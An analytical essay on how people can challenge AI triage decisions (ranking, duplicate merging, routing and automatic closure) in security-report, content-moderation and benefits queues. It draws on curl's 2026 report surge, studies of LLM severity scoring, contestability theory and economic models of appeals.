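# Challenging AI triage decisions in security, content moderation and benefits queues

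## How AI triage queues work and who they affect

Triage means sorting incoming cases to decide which get scarce human attention, in what order, and which get none. In a hospital, for example, a nurse decides who sees a doctor first. In an AI triage queue, software does part of this sorting. Software companies use these queues for reports of security flaws, security teams for alerts about possible attacks, online platforms for complaints about posts, and public agencies for benefit claims.

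Triage software can rank a waiting case against the others, merge it into an earlier case as a duplicate, route it to a particular team or channel, or close it before anyone has read it. Each of these actions can determine whether the case is ever investigated.

In 2026, the problem is clearest in vulnerability reports, in which someone tells a software maker about a flaw that an attacker could exploit. AI tools have made these flaws far easier to find, but the number of people who can check the reports has not grown to match.

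### The shortage of attention

curl is a free tool and code library for moving data over the internet. It runs on billions of devices, and a small team of maintainers looks after it. Until January 2026 the project paid a bounty, a cash reward for outsiders who reported flaws. By mid-2025, according to Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, roughly 20% of the reports were AI "slop" (fluent accounts of flaws that do not exist) and only about 5% were valid. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, ended the bounty to remove the incentive, and took reports off HackerOne, the commercial platform that had carried them. Stenberg soon called the change of platform a mistake, and reports went back to HackerOne on March 1, still with no money attached.

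The junk reports then stopped coming, but curl's workload grew. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, called the new situation "high quality chaos" and dated its start to around March. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to figures the blogger Willison (2026) quoted from the same post.

Better reports take longer to handle. Someone can reject a slop report about a nonexistent function by looking for the function. When a report is technically correct, someone must still decide whether the defect endangers anyone, which takes hours to days per report according to Stenberg (2026) in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. Often the defect does not, and about 43% of the reports curl received earlier in the year described what Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, calls "just a bug".

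The curl maintainers kept their reporting form closed in July and accepted no vulnerability reports that month. On September 15, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst curl flaws in years, which could not have been submitted through the form in July. Under rare conditions, the flaw would let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and fixed it in the October release, along with 21 less serious vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026).

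Microsoft has the same problem despite having far more staff. In *Needle problem?*, Casey Ellis (2026), who helped build Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, reported figures from a talk by Joe Miller about the company's queue. Submissions have risen tenfold, to around 10,000 a month. The share with "nothing to fix" peaked at 42% and has fallen to 24%, but an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported flaw does not exist. If these figures are right, at an hour per report, disproving 24% of 10,000 reports takes 2,400 hours a month, the work of about fifteen full-time engineers. That is almost six times the 420 hours it would have taken at the old volume of about 1,000 reports a month, even at the 42% rate.

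Producing a finding costs very little compared with reviewing it. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them came to $128,000 in labour.

Fixing bugs also takes time. Burke (2026) reported in *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* that in April alone the model Claude Mythos Preview uncovered 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, and was finding them faster than the company could patch them. The scarce resource is therefore defender attention, meaning the hours of everyone who checks, fixes or responds to security problems.

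Microsoft is responding partly with more software. Its post *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) mentions "AI-driven prioritization and agentic workflows" alongside continued investment in human review. Another Microsoft post, *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (2026), mentions new automation to validate the quality and severity of vulnerabilities, with human developers "in the loop". Neither post gives the share of reports that software ranks or closes on its own.

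### What the software does to a case

A ranking decision sets a case's place in the queue, usually starting from a score. For vulnerabilities, the common one is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An assessor answers eight questions: where an attacker can reach the flaw from, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a victim must act, whether the effects cross into components under a separate security authority, and how badly the attack harms each of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each answer has a fixed weight, and a fixed formula turns the weights into a score. Scores up to 3.9 are Low, up to 6.9 Medium, up to 8.9 High, and the rest Critical. People then work through the queue from the top.

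Only the eight answers require judgement. In an example from *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026), interpreting one answer differently moves the score by up to 1.4 points, which can change the severity level. Feng, Li and Zhang asked eight large language models (LLMs) to score 240 reports whose severity the vendor and the researcher had already agreed. The best combination of model and prompt got the level right 49.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for always answering "Medium". Every combination overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports.

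The models tested were old by late 2026 (GPT-4o was among the best), so a current one would probably do better, but the tendency to score flaws too high may be harder to correct. Feng and colleagues point out that a high score needs only one plausible path to harm, whereas a low score needs evidence that no worse path exists, which reports seldom supply. Reporters also have a reason to describe the worst case, since rewards tend to grow with severity. As a result, minor flaws are rated High and compete with serious ones. This changes the order of the queue, which an equal rise in every score would not do.

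A merging decision treats a case as a duplicate of an earlier one, which becomes the canonical report, and nobody handles the duplicate separately. There is demand for merging. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complaining of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools".

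Software typically finds duplicates by measuring how alike two texts are. Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025), in *GPTrace*, do this for program crashes, and the steps would be much the same for written reports:

1. Collect the text that describes each crash, such as the list of functions that were running at the time, and strip out the noise.
2. Pass each text through a language model to get an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
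3. Scale the embeddings of each crash to equal length, add them up, and measure the distance between every pair of crashes.
4. Group crashes that lie closer together than some threshold, and treat each group as one bug.

The threshold largely determines how crashes are grouped. If it is too tight, people investigate the same bug repeatedly, and if it is too loose, different bugs land in one group. GPTrace tries a range of thresholds and, among the groupings that do well on two statistical tests, keeps the one with the fewest groups, because every extra group means more human labour. Herter and colleagues accept that this may hide a bug, but argue that the bug will probably turn up again in a later round of testing. That is reasonable for an automated tester that keeps producing crashes, but a person who is told that their report is a duplicate may never send it again.

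GPTrace's average "purity" was 98% on more than 300,000 crashes from 14 programs, with 85% and 83% on the two hardest programs. Purity is the share of all crashes that belong to the most common bug in their group. It barely falls when a rare bug is wrongly merged into a large group. On one program with eight bugs, two alternative embedding models put every crash into a single group and still scored 79%, because one bug caused most of the crashes. A developer who opened one crash from that group would have found only one of the eight bugs.

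Routing sends a case to a particular team or channel. Since October 26, 2026, curl has handled flaws of low and medium severity on a public issue tracker and kept only high and critical ones private. People make this decision at curl, but if a queue relied on a model's severity score and the model rated a flaw too low, attackers could see the flaw before a fix existed. Stenberg considers that risk low because researchers almost never understate what they have found.

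Automatic closure, which ends a case on an AI verdict before any person has read it, is the simplest operation to build. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of verdict by telling GPT-5 that it was an expert bounty reviewer, giving it a report from HackerOne, and allowing it to output only 1 for valid or 0 for invalid. GPT-5 recognised 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82%, while accepting every report would have scored 86%, because 86% of the reports were valid. Only about a third of the reports it marked invalid were actually invalid.

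That last figure depends on the mix of reports, and a real queue contains more bad ones than HackerOne's published archive does. If GPT-5's error rates held in a queue of 10,000 reports a month, 24% of them empty, automatic closure would remove about 660 empty reports and about 670 genuine ones. A newer model should do better than one from 2025, but it would have to be very accurate before its rejections could go unread. The error rates are also measured against human reviewers' past decisions, which are imperfect. Zheng and colleagues found that among near-identical reports, those from reporters with a higher reputation fared better.

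### Reports A, B and C

Suppose two researchers report different flaws in the same header-reading function of a widely used code library. Report A describes a header so long that the function writes past the end of its memory buffer. Report B describes the function using a block of memory after releasing it. The root causes differ, but both reports name the same function and file and describe memory corruption. The distance between their embeddings is below the threshold, so the software merges B into A. A developer then fixes A by adding a length check and closes the ticket, leaving B's flaw in the code with no open ticket for it.

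Incomplete fixes are common enough that people go looking for them. Stenberg writes that when curl announces a batch of vulnerabilities, an "army of AI-using researchers" feeds the fixes to models to find similar mistakes nearby or omissions in the fixes. Attackers can do the same. When the library's developers publish the patch for A, they draw attention to the function that still contains B's flaw.

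Report C describes a real, medium-severity flaw in another part of the library. It is 400th in a queue from which reviewers read 100 reports a week. If nothing overtakes it, someone reads it in the fourth week. If *n* higher-ranked reports arrive every week, the wait becomes 400 / (100 − *n*) weeks, which is 16 weeks when *n* is 75 and 40 weeks when *n* is 90. Once *n* reaches 100, nobody ever reads or rejects C.

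An affected party is anyone who bears the result of a triage decision, including people who filed nothing. B's reporter loses the credit and any bounty, and may be unable to check the match if A is still confidential. Users of the library lose more, because they install the patched version and have no way of learning that they are still exposed to a flaw somebody had already reported. Other people in the queue gain a little at first because the merge saved a reviewer some time, but they lose out later if someone rediscovers the flaw and the checking has to start again.

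C's reporter waits without an answer and may stop reporting. Shubham Shah, a researcher quoted by Help Net Security, said organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports, and that he could not see himself continuing to send good research to certain programmes. Users run the flawed code while C waits, and anyone with similar tools may find the same flaw. Everyone ranked below C waits as well. Moving C up would help its reporter and the code's users, but would push someone else down.

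### Appeal, override, explanation and audit

Contestability is an affected party's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. Four practices are relevant to it, and people often confuse them.

- An appeal is a request by an affected party for a fresh decision, as when B's reporter asks a person to compare the two root causes.
- An override is a human reviewer's departure from the machine's output, as when a reviewer separates B from A, whether or not anyone asked.
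- An explanation gives B's reporter the grounds for the merge, such as which report the software matched and on what evidence, and by itself changes nothing.
- An audit is an examination of many past decisions to learn how often, and for whom, the queue goes wrong.

curl offers two of these to reporters. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a member of the security team confirms that a human has seen each report, and the team explains any rejection. In the public tracker, anyone who brings a convincing argument against a severity rating can get a reassessment. A reporter can also go over the project's head. In February 2026 one took curl's refusal to issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) to MITRE, the body that rules on such disputes. MITRE sided with curl on June 24, after more than four months. The project had fixed the bug itself the previous December.

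Appeals are a poor measure of how often a queue makes mistakes. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, so B's merge counts toward it only if B's reporter suspects a mistake and appeals. An audit could catch the merge if someone kept a decision record, meaning the stored inputs, model version, scores, comparison cases and human actions needed to reconstruct the decision.

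### Moderation and benefits queues

A content moderation queue has the same structure. Users flag posts or ask for deleted ones to be restored, reviewers can look at only some of the requests, and software picks which. Two complaints about one account can concern different posts, just as A and B concern different flaws. A benefits office sorts claims by apparent urgency or risk of error, and a claim that keeps being overtaken by newer ones is in the same position as C. In both settings, the harm also reaches people outside the queue, such as the target of a threatening post that stays up or a claimant's children.

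Submitters have different incentives to game each queue. Some vulnerability reporters try to game theirs, and Ellis notes that people sent spam in the hope of a payout long before AI. Ding and colleagues describe a subtler trick, in which a model finds a flaw that developers quietly fixed years ago and reports it as new. Moderation queues face organised groups who flag an opponent's posts in bulk. Benefits offices also face fraud, but most claimants file one claim about their own lives and gain nothing from flooding the office. It is therefore safer to explain in detail how the software decides to a claimant than to an anonymous bounty hunter, who can use the explanation to tailor the next hundred submissions.

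People in these queues also have different claims on the reviewer's time. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that maintainers owed security reporters a prompt answer because the reporters brought scarce insight and kept it confidential, and that this obligation ends now that anyone can get the same insight from an LLM. On that view, a volunteer may decline a report. People who meet the conditions for a benefit, however, are legally entitled to it and usually have a right to contest a refusal. Moderation falls somewhere in between, with duties that depend on the platform's terms and on where the user lives. curl's maintainers could close their form for a month to recover, but a benefits office that did so would leave people without money they are legally owed.

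## Arguments about what should be open to challenge

Most people who write about contestability agree that someone harmed by a wrong automated decision should be able to do something about it, but they disagree about what. Some think it is enough that a person can get one past decision reversed. Others want a continuing relationship between the people affected and the people in charge, or a right to evidence. These proposals would give very different things to B's reporter, whose report the software merged into A, and to C's reporter, whose report is 400th in the queue.

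### Competing definitions

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) deliberately define contestability narrowly, as the provision of information that someone can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". Revoking here includes reviewing, correcting or rerunning a decision as well as reversing it. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but need not prove the decision wrong. For simplicity, they assume that a machine made the decision alone and that a layperson wants to challenge it.

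B fits this account well because the merge is one past decision about one report, and B's reporter needs enough information to get a person to look again. C fits badly because nobody has made a decision about it that could be revoked, and its position changes whenever another report comes in.

Design researchers tend to prefer a broader account. *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024) describes contestable AI as open to human dispute and intervention throughout its lifecycle. On this view, people contest a system through a continuing exchange with the humans who control it, and that exchange can begin before the system is switched on. B's reporter could ask a person to undo the merge and also argue that the similarity threshold is too loose for a queue where a wrong merge hides a flaw. C's reporter could object to a policy that lets low-ranked reports wait forever.

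Huang and Grote think the broad account conflates two questions. Whether an operator is justified in using a model at all depends on the model's record across everyone it affects, which experts have to check. A layperson needs different information to challenge one decision. That is a good reason to separate the questions for B, but for C they are almost the same, because the policy itself keeps C waiting.

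*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina et al., 2025) gives a broad mathematical definition of contestability. Under this definition, a challenge succeeds if it corrects the decision or changes the system, for example by prompting an audit or a model update. A system is contestable if every stakeholder could successfully challenge at least one decision. This condition is weak, because a queue could meet it while rejecting nearly every justified appeal. The paper's overall score also includes the success rate of the least successful stakeholder, but an operator could raise that rate by granting bad appeals.

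Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues for a right to evidence. A loan applicant who hears that she has "insufficient credit history" has an explanation, but she cannot check that the lender read her history correctly, compare herself with similar applicants, or find out whether a correction would change the result. Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail:

1. The person does not know the reason for the decision.
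2. The person knows the reason but cannot check it.
3. There is nobody to appeal to.
4. The appeal body has no standards to apply.
5. The person wins and nothing changes.

An explanation deals only with the first obstacle. B's reporter has been told that the report is a duplicate but cannot see A, so they still face the second. C's reporter still faces the first, because nobody has told them that there is anything to explain.

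Stewart supports the argument with 168 legal and regulatory disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. In the disputes that had ended, the side challenging the algorithm won 101 of 109 cases (93%) when it had some evidence of how the system behaved, and 1 of 11 (9%) when it had none. Large settlements count as wins. When the challenger had evidence, the quality of the operator's explanation made almost no difference to the result.

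Stewart warns that lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove and that judges may grant access more readily in strong ones, so the gap does not show that evidence causes success. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted challengers as having access if they could make a specific, testable claim, which partly measures how strong their case was. Three of the ten losses without access were disputes with Uber or Lyft that ended over arbitration clauses, where better evidence about the algorithm would probably not have changed the outcome. The fairness argument, that people should not lose because they could not get the evidence, does not depend on these figures.

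### Recourse and contestation

Recourse means helping someone get a better decision next time. For example, an applicant rejected by hiring software might learn that one more internship would have led to an interview. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish recourse from contestation in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Recourse assumes the decision is right and helps the person change the facts so that the decision changes too, while contestation starts from the possibility that the decision does not match the facts as they already are.

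Suppose C's reporter learns that reports with a working exploit rank higher, writes one, and C moves up. This is useful recourse if the software had ranked the original report correctly, but if it had misread C, the reporter has done extra work to make up for the software's mistake. Huang and Grote make a similar complaint about recourse in general, that it leaves the person to change when the decision may be wrong. B's reporter cannot honestly use recourse at all. They cannot change the cause of the flaw, only reword the report until the software stops matching it with A, and the author of a true duplicate could do the same.

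Recourse is also less useful in a queue than at a bank. A bank can lend to every applicant who pays off their debts, but a team that reads 100 reports a week cannot move every report up the queue. If every reporter adds an exploit to their report, the order stays much the same and each report takes longer to read.

Facts that help with recourse are usually useless for contestation, and vice versa. Huang and Grote give the example of an applicant who would have been offered an interview if he had been white. He cannot act on that fact, but it gives him powerful grounds for complaint. Reputation might play a similar part in a bounty queue, since near-identical reports to HackerOne have fared better when they came from better-regarded reporters. If C would have ranked higher under a famous name, its reporter has grounds for complaint, provided that ranking by reputation is improper. The operator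 would probably reply that reputation predicts whether a report is valid. The dispute would then be about the rule of ranking by reputation, with C only as an example.

### Whether an explanation of B's score would help

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. For B, let *y* be 1 if it has the same root cause as A and 0 if not. Merging the two reports is *normatively* correct if *y* = 1. The software cannot observe *y*, only the text of the two reports, *x*. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that two reports with these texts share a root cause, and let τ be the probability above which the operator has decided that merging is worth the risk. Merging is *epistemically* correct if *p*(*x*) > τ. The software decides using an estimate of *p*(*x*) and stored text, either of which may be wrong.

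Suppose that 90% of report pairs that look like A and B are duplicates, and that the operator merges any pair with more than an 80% chance of being duplicates. Suppose also that A and B are among the 10% that are not. Merging them is still justified by the evidence, so B's reporter cannot win by attacking the software's reasoning.

Suppose the operator explains the score in full. The distance between the reports was 0.12, the limit for merging was 0.20, and the features that mattered most were the function name, the file name and the words "memory corruption". All of this could be true whether the flaws were the same or different, so it doesn't help B's reporter, who needs to show that the root causes differ. The distance is also not a probability, so nobody knows how often the software is right at 0.12 unless the operator has checked past merges.

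More elaborate explanations do not solve this. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three common methods:

- A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision.
- LIME fits a simple linear model to the software's behaviour around the case, to estimate which way each feature pushed the result.
- Anchors finds a set of features that is nearly always enough to produce the result in similar cases.

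Each can clash with common sense. A counterfactual might show that B would have stayed separate if it had not named the function, and it seems absurd that deleting a name should turn one bug into two. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even when common sense is right, such a clash shows only that the software makes an error somewhere near the case. If two nearly identical reports should get the same decision and do not, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the one about the imaginary report, in which case the software should have merged both versions of B.

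They then identify three kinds of evidence that would justify a reversal by the operator's own standards.

**Disagreement between equally good models.** Developers could usually have built many models that fit the data equally well. If seven in ten of these would merge reports A and B and three would not, at least three are wrong whichever answer is right, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. That seems a good reason for a person to look at B. Agreement between the models would not show that they are right, though, because all ten may make the same mistake if neither report states its root cause clearly.

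**Wrong input values.** Suppose the software recorded that an attacker needs an account to exploit C, when the report says that no account is needed. If correcting that value would move C up the queue, the operator can hardly object without doubting its own scoring system. This may be the best ground for C's reporter to challenge the decision. It helps B's reporter only if the software also recorded something about B incorrectly, such as which function B concerns.

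**Overruling evidence** is relevant facts that the software did not take into account. For B, someone could apply the fix for A and run the input that triggers B's flaw. If the program still fails, closing B was a mistake, either because the flaws are different or because the fix was incomplete. For C, the evidence might be a sign that attackers are already using the flaw.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor makes no more mistakes on average when it has more evidence. They also appeal to a wider principle that new evidence never lowers expected value, but this holds only when using the evidence takes almost no resources. In triage, examining new evidence in one case takes defenders' attention away from other cases. This is a reason to favour evidence that a machine can check, such as a repeatable crash.

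### Testing with altered inputs

Stewart's main proposal is "counterfactual interrogation", a right to put altered versions of one's own case through the system. A person would have 30 days after an adverse decision to request access, and could then submit up to 50 altered cases to the same version of the model that made the decision. The interface would return a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank, but nothing about the model's internals. If the operator had not kept that version of the model, the presumption would favour the person.

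The alterations should be ones that make no legitimate difference. In Stewart's example, hiring software gives Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer must then justify the difference. Any of four results would give grounds for an appeal:

- The alteration reverses the decision.
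- It moves the person's rank by more than 15 percentile points.
- It moves the rank by more than 5 points when the person is within 10 points of the cut-off.
- At least three alterations show a pattern consistent with known discrimination.

Huang and Grote make a similar proposal for a different reason. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, so an operator could choose to disclose only the harmless ones. Huang and Grote would let the person choose the questions, up to a limit, with help from a case worker who knows the system. They also point out that some features affect a result only in combination. For example, being white or being a man might not have changed a result on its own, but being a white man would have. Six yes-or-no features have 63 such combinations, more than Stewart's 50 queries. If the only problem is bad data, they note that it is easier to show people their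 record and ask whether it is right.

B's reporter could run the test by replacing "memory corruption" with "use of released memory" and seeing whether the software keeps the reports apart. If it does, the merge depended on wording, which is a fair reason for a person to review it. The merge could still be right, because rewording might also separate two true duplicates.

The test works less well for C. Suppose 500 reports arrive each week and C outranks 80% of them. Then 100 reports overtake it every week, and nobody ever reads it. If a harmless rewording raised C above 82% of arrivals, only 90 would overtake it each week, and someone would read it in about 40 weeks. This 2-point shift is too small for either of Stewart's percentile tests. Stewart also estimates from informal testing that scores vary by 2 to 5 points between inputs with the same meaning, so the shift is no bigger than that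 variation. C could still qualify under the first test, but only if the operator accepted "never read" as a decision.

### Why ranks and merges are harder to contest

A yes-or-no decision usually compares one case with a fixed standard. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that an item's position in a ranking also depends on how it compares with all the other candidates. The software may have scored C correctly and overrated 200 of the reports above it, which is plausible given how often language models overrate severity. C's reporter could not discover this even by altering C fifty times, because the evidence is in 399 other people's reports, many of them confidential. The operator could reconstruct C's rank later only if it had kept both the model and the whole queue as it stood. The people whose reports would move down if C's reporter won have no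 say in the appeal.

When report B is merged into report A, A is the only case needed for comparison, but it may be confidential. B's reporter understands B and the operator holds A, but judging whether they share a root cause requires knowledge of both.

Delay creates a different problem because there may be no decision to contest. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises a procedure proposed by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues that starts with a decision, followed by notice of the decision and of the chance to contest it, an explanation, a way to object, and a review. C's reporter gets no notice because there has been no decision, so Stewart's 30 days never start.

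The same article describes how the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban distinguish contestation *rules*, which set details such as notice and deadlines in advance, from contestation *standards*, which establish only that people may contest and leave the details for later. A bare standard would do little for C. A rule could treat any report still unread after 60 days as refused and require the operator to tell the person who submitted it. C's reporter would then have a refusal to appeal, but the rule would not provide more people to hear the appeal.

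The library's users are the people most exposed, but they may not know that there is a case, because the operator cannot tell them about B without also telling attackers. Huang and Grote's definition and Stewart's testing right both apply only to the person who received the decision, so neither helps these users. Even if they found out, they might not know whom to ask, since one company may have built the embedding model, another may run the reporting platform, and a volunteer project may maintain the code. Balayn and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem, and they raise the possibility of collective contestation. A group acting for users could demand figures on wrong merges without knowing that B exists.

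### Individual rights and system-wide remedies

The practical argument for individual rights is that the person affected often knows something nobody else does. B's reporter has studied the flaw and may be the only person who can see immediately that the merge is wrong. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* also places the burden of proof on the operator. On that view, B's reporter would only have to raise a reasonable doubt, and the operator would have to show that one fix resolves both flaws.

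Another argument for individual challenges is based on dignity. Huang and Grote say that replacing them with assessments of the whole system takes away people's agency, because experts then decide everything on their behalf.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) bases the case for allowing challenges on accountability. People judge power partly by whether they have a voice, get reasons they can understand, and can obtain a "credible second look" from someone impartial. An accurate system can still fail to provide any of these. Because this argument concerns what people will accept, an operator might try to satisfy it with a polite appeals process that changes nothing. Abiri warns against such "legitimacy-washing" and wants remedies that correct the rules as well as individual outcomes.

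One argument for system-wide remedies is that they can correct errors nobody appeals. Suppose a queue makes 1,000 merges a month, 50 of them wrong, and one in ten affected reporters notices and appeals. Even if every appeal succeeds, 45 errors remain. An auditor who checked 200 merges at random would expect to find about ten errors, most of which nobody had appealed. If most of these errors came from merging reports of two different memory flaws in the same function, the operator could reopen every past merge of that type. B would then get a proper review even if its reporter had given up.

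For C, an audit is probably more useful than an appeal, because an auditor can compare a random sample of low-ranked reports with those at the top, and C's reporter cannot. An impact assessment can be done even earlier, before the operator turns on automatic merging. It can identify who would be hurt if the threshold were too loose, and let reporters and users object while the design is still easy to change.

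Some philosophers would rely much more on system-wide checks. Huang and Grote cite proposals to judge models by their effects on society, or to have independent institutions establish their safety, as happens with medicines. These critics doubt that laypeople can make good use of explanations, and B's similarity score is weak evidence, which gives them some support. But an audit of the whole system cannot show whether a particular decision was right. Stewart points out that a rejected applicant cannot use a 3% disparity across all applicants to contest her own rejection. Similarly, if B's reporter learned that 5% of merges are wrong, they still would not know whether B's merge was one of them.

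Stewart treats the two approaches as complements, since individual evidence can prompt an investigation and an investigation can support individual claims. That seems right, but in a triage queue, appeals and audits also compete for the same few skilled people.

### Disclosure and gaming

The main objection to all this is that spammers and attackers would also learn how the queue works. Huang and Grote accept that people who understand a model can manipulate it, and that those who already have advantages are best able to. Repeated queries may also let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it.

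Stewart replies that 50 queries would explore less than 1% of the possible inputs to a system with 10 to 50 features, which is far too little to reconstruct it. Operators could also limit repeated use and look for coordinated patterns. Stewart cites fair housing testing in the United States as a precedent, in which testers submit paired applications that differ only in a characteristic such as race. This testing has operated since 1968 without the gaming that people predicted.

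This reply is more convincing for hiring than for a bounty queue, where a spammer does not need to reconstruct the model. Two queries might be enough to learn that the phrase "remote code execution" lifts a report 200 places, and the spammer could then put it in the next hundred reports. Stewart's test is designed to detect this kind of sensitivity. The fair housing precedent mostly supports testing by intermediaries, because fair housing testers are trained people working for civil rights organisations.

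For fraud detection and abuse prevention, Stewart proposes intermediaries. Licensed representatives could examine a system on someone's behalf, regulators could run the tests, or a neutral third party could hold the results. In a security queue, a neutral reviewer could compare A and B in confidence and tell B's reporter only whether the root causes match. This would protect A but take more skilled time. Stewart also suggests delaying access until the information is no longer useful for gaming the system, but that would work poorly for B, because the patch that ends the need to keep A secret also points attackers towards B's flaw.

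Operators can game the tests too, by making the test copy behave better than the live system. Stewart compares this to cheating on vehicle emissions tests and proposes unannounced checks by regulators.

Another answer is to give reasons without thresholds. When it is not feasible to explain each decision in full, Abiri suggests published principles for the system and short, plain letters for decisions with serious consequences. A letter to B's reporter could say that both reports describe memory corruption in the same function, and invite them to explain a different cause or send an input that still fails after the fix. It would leave out the distance and the limit. Those numbers could not have shown that the merge was wrong, so B's reporter would lose very little without them. The letter would also help a spammer very little, because a working crash is harder to fake than a phrase.

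C is more difficult because spammers would copy the same details that would help an honest reporter check a rank. The operator could safely tell C's reporter that the report is still waiting and show them the facts it has recorded about the flaw, so that they can correct mistakes. A neutral reviewer would have to check how the software weighed those facts against the facts in other people's reports.

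*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) distinguishes contestation, in which people make explicit demands of identifiable actors, from resistance, in which they evade or subvert a system. An operator that uses secrecy to block contestation and prevent gaming may end up with more resistance. If B's reporter cannot appeal, they can still reword the report and resubmit it from another account, which adds another report to the queue.

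## Models of appeals when reviewers' time is scarce

Appeals and audits both need skilled reviewers, so an operator must divide reviewers' hours between the two. Economists have studied a version of this problem in the courts, where judges can rehear only a small share of the cases that might contain a mistake. Their models show when appeals find errors without taking much of the judges' time, but several of the models' assumptions don't hold in triage queues.

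### Shavell's model

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that letting the losing side decide whether to appeal uses fewer resources than rehearing cases at random, because losers often know whether the decision was wrong. Most decisions reheard at random would be right. If people with sound complaints appeal and others do not, the court can correct many errors while hearing few cases.

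People will sort themselves this way only if appealing has the right cost. Let *G* be the gain from a reversal, *w* the chance that an appeal succeeds when the decision was wrong, and *r* the chance when it was right. If reviewers are any good, *w* is larger than *r*. When an appeal costs *c* in time and money, only people with wrong decisions will appeal if

*wG* > *c* > *rG*.

If *c* is too low, everyone appeals. The court can then add a fee, *f*, so that *c* + *f* falls between the two returns.

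Suppose a successful appeal wins a $1,000 bounty, and that 80% of sound appeals and 5% of unsound ones succeed. An appeal is then worth $800 on average to a reporter whose report was wrongly closed and $50 to one whose report was correctly closed. If writing it takes $20 worth of time, both will appeal. A $50 fee raises the cost of appealing to $70, so only the sound appeal is still worth making. Any fee between $30 and $780 would do the same.

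Setting a fee gets harder when people have different amounts at stake. A sound appeal over a $200 bounty is worth $160, while an unsound one over a $10,000 bounty is worth $500. A fee would have to be under $140 to keep the sound appeal and over $480 to deter the unsound one, so no single fee can do both. The court also can't charge the two people different fees, because it can't tell them apart when they file.

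Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, questions Shavell's assumption that appeal judges decide only on what happened at trial and infer nothing from the appeal itself. If people appeal only when a decision was wrong, judges can infer the error from the appeal and have no reason to read the file. But if judges reverse every decision without reading, everyone who loses will appeal, and an appeal will no longer show that the decision was wrong. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process"*, defends the assumption by arguing that courts can prevent this inference by restricting judges to the trial record. A triage team would need a similar rule, especially if it retrains its software on past appeals, because the software could learn to reopen any case that someone complains about.

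The model also relies on people knowing whether the decision was wrong. B's reporter probably knows, but C's reporter does not, because they pasted in an AI finding they do not understand. They have no private knowledge to contribute and may believe that a correct closure was a mistake.

For appeals to correct errors, people must also expect a fair hearing. Hylton and Kim (2026), in *The Economics of Appeals*, find that appeal courts do little to correct errors if litigants are pessimistic enough about their chances. An operator with a reputation for ignoring appeals might therefore receive very few, even if many of its decisions were wrong.

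Appeals can improve even decisions that nobody challenges. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that adjudicators make better decisions when they know those decisions may be reversed, and that this costs little if they change their decisions before anyone appeals. Software has no such motive, so the effect depends on its operator. An operator that loses money on each wrong closure has a reason to close fewer doubtful cases, while one that loses nothing may close more and rely on appeals to catch the mistakes.

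### Effort as a screen

Effort can discourage unsound appeals in the same way as a fee. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) studied welfare programmes in which the government cannot observe who needs help most. They call a burden an "ordeal" if people must bear it to qualify and it produces nothing. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another would gain 10. If the ordeal reduces an applicant's wellbeing by 11 units, the first person still gains 89 by applying, while the second would lose 1 and so does not apply.

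A restriction can even help the person it burdens. In one of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples, the government wants to transfer money to a low earner, but a high earner could work less and pose as one. If recipients may earn up to 4.375, which is what the low earner would choose, the largest transfer that does not tempt the high earner is 1.25. If they may earn only 3.6, posing becomes less attractive and the transfer can rise to 1.575. The low earner's utility rises from 3.454 to 3.500 despite the lost earnings. By the same logic, people with sound appeals might accept a tedious form if it deterred enough others to cut the wait for an answer from two months to a week.

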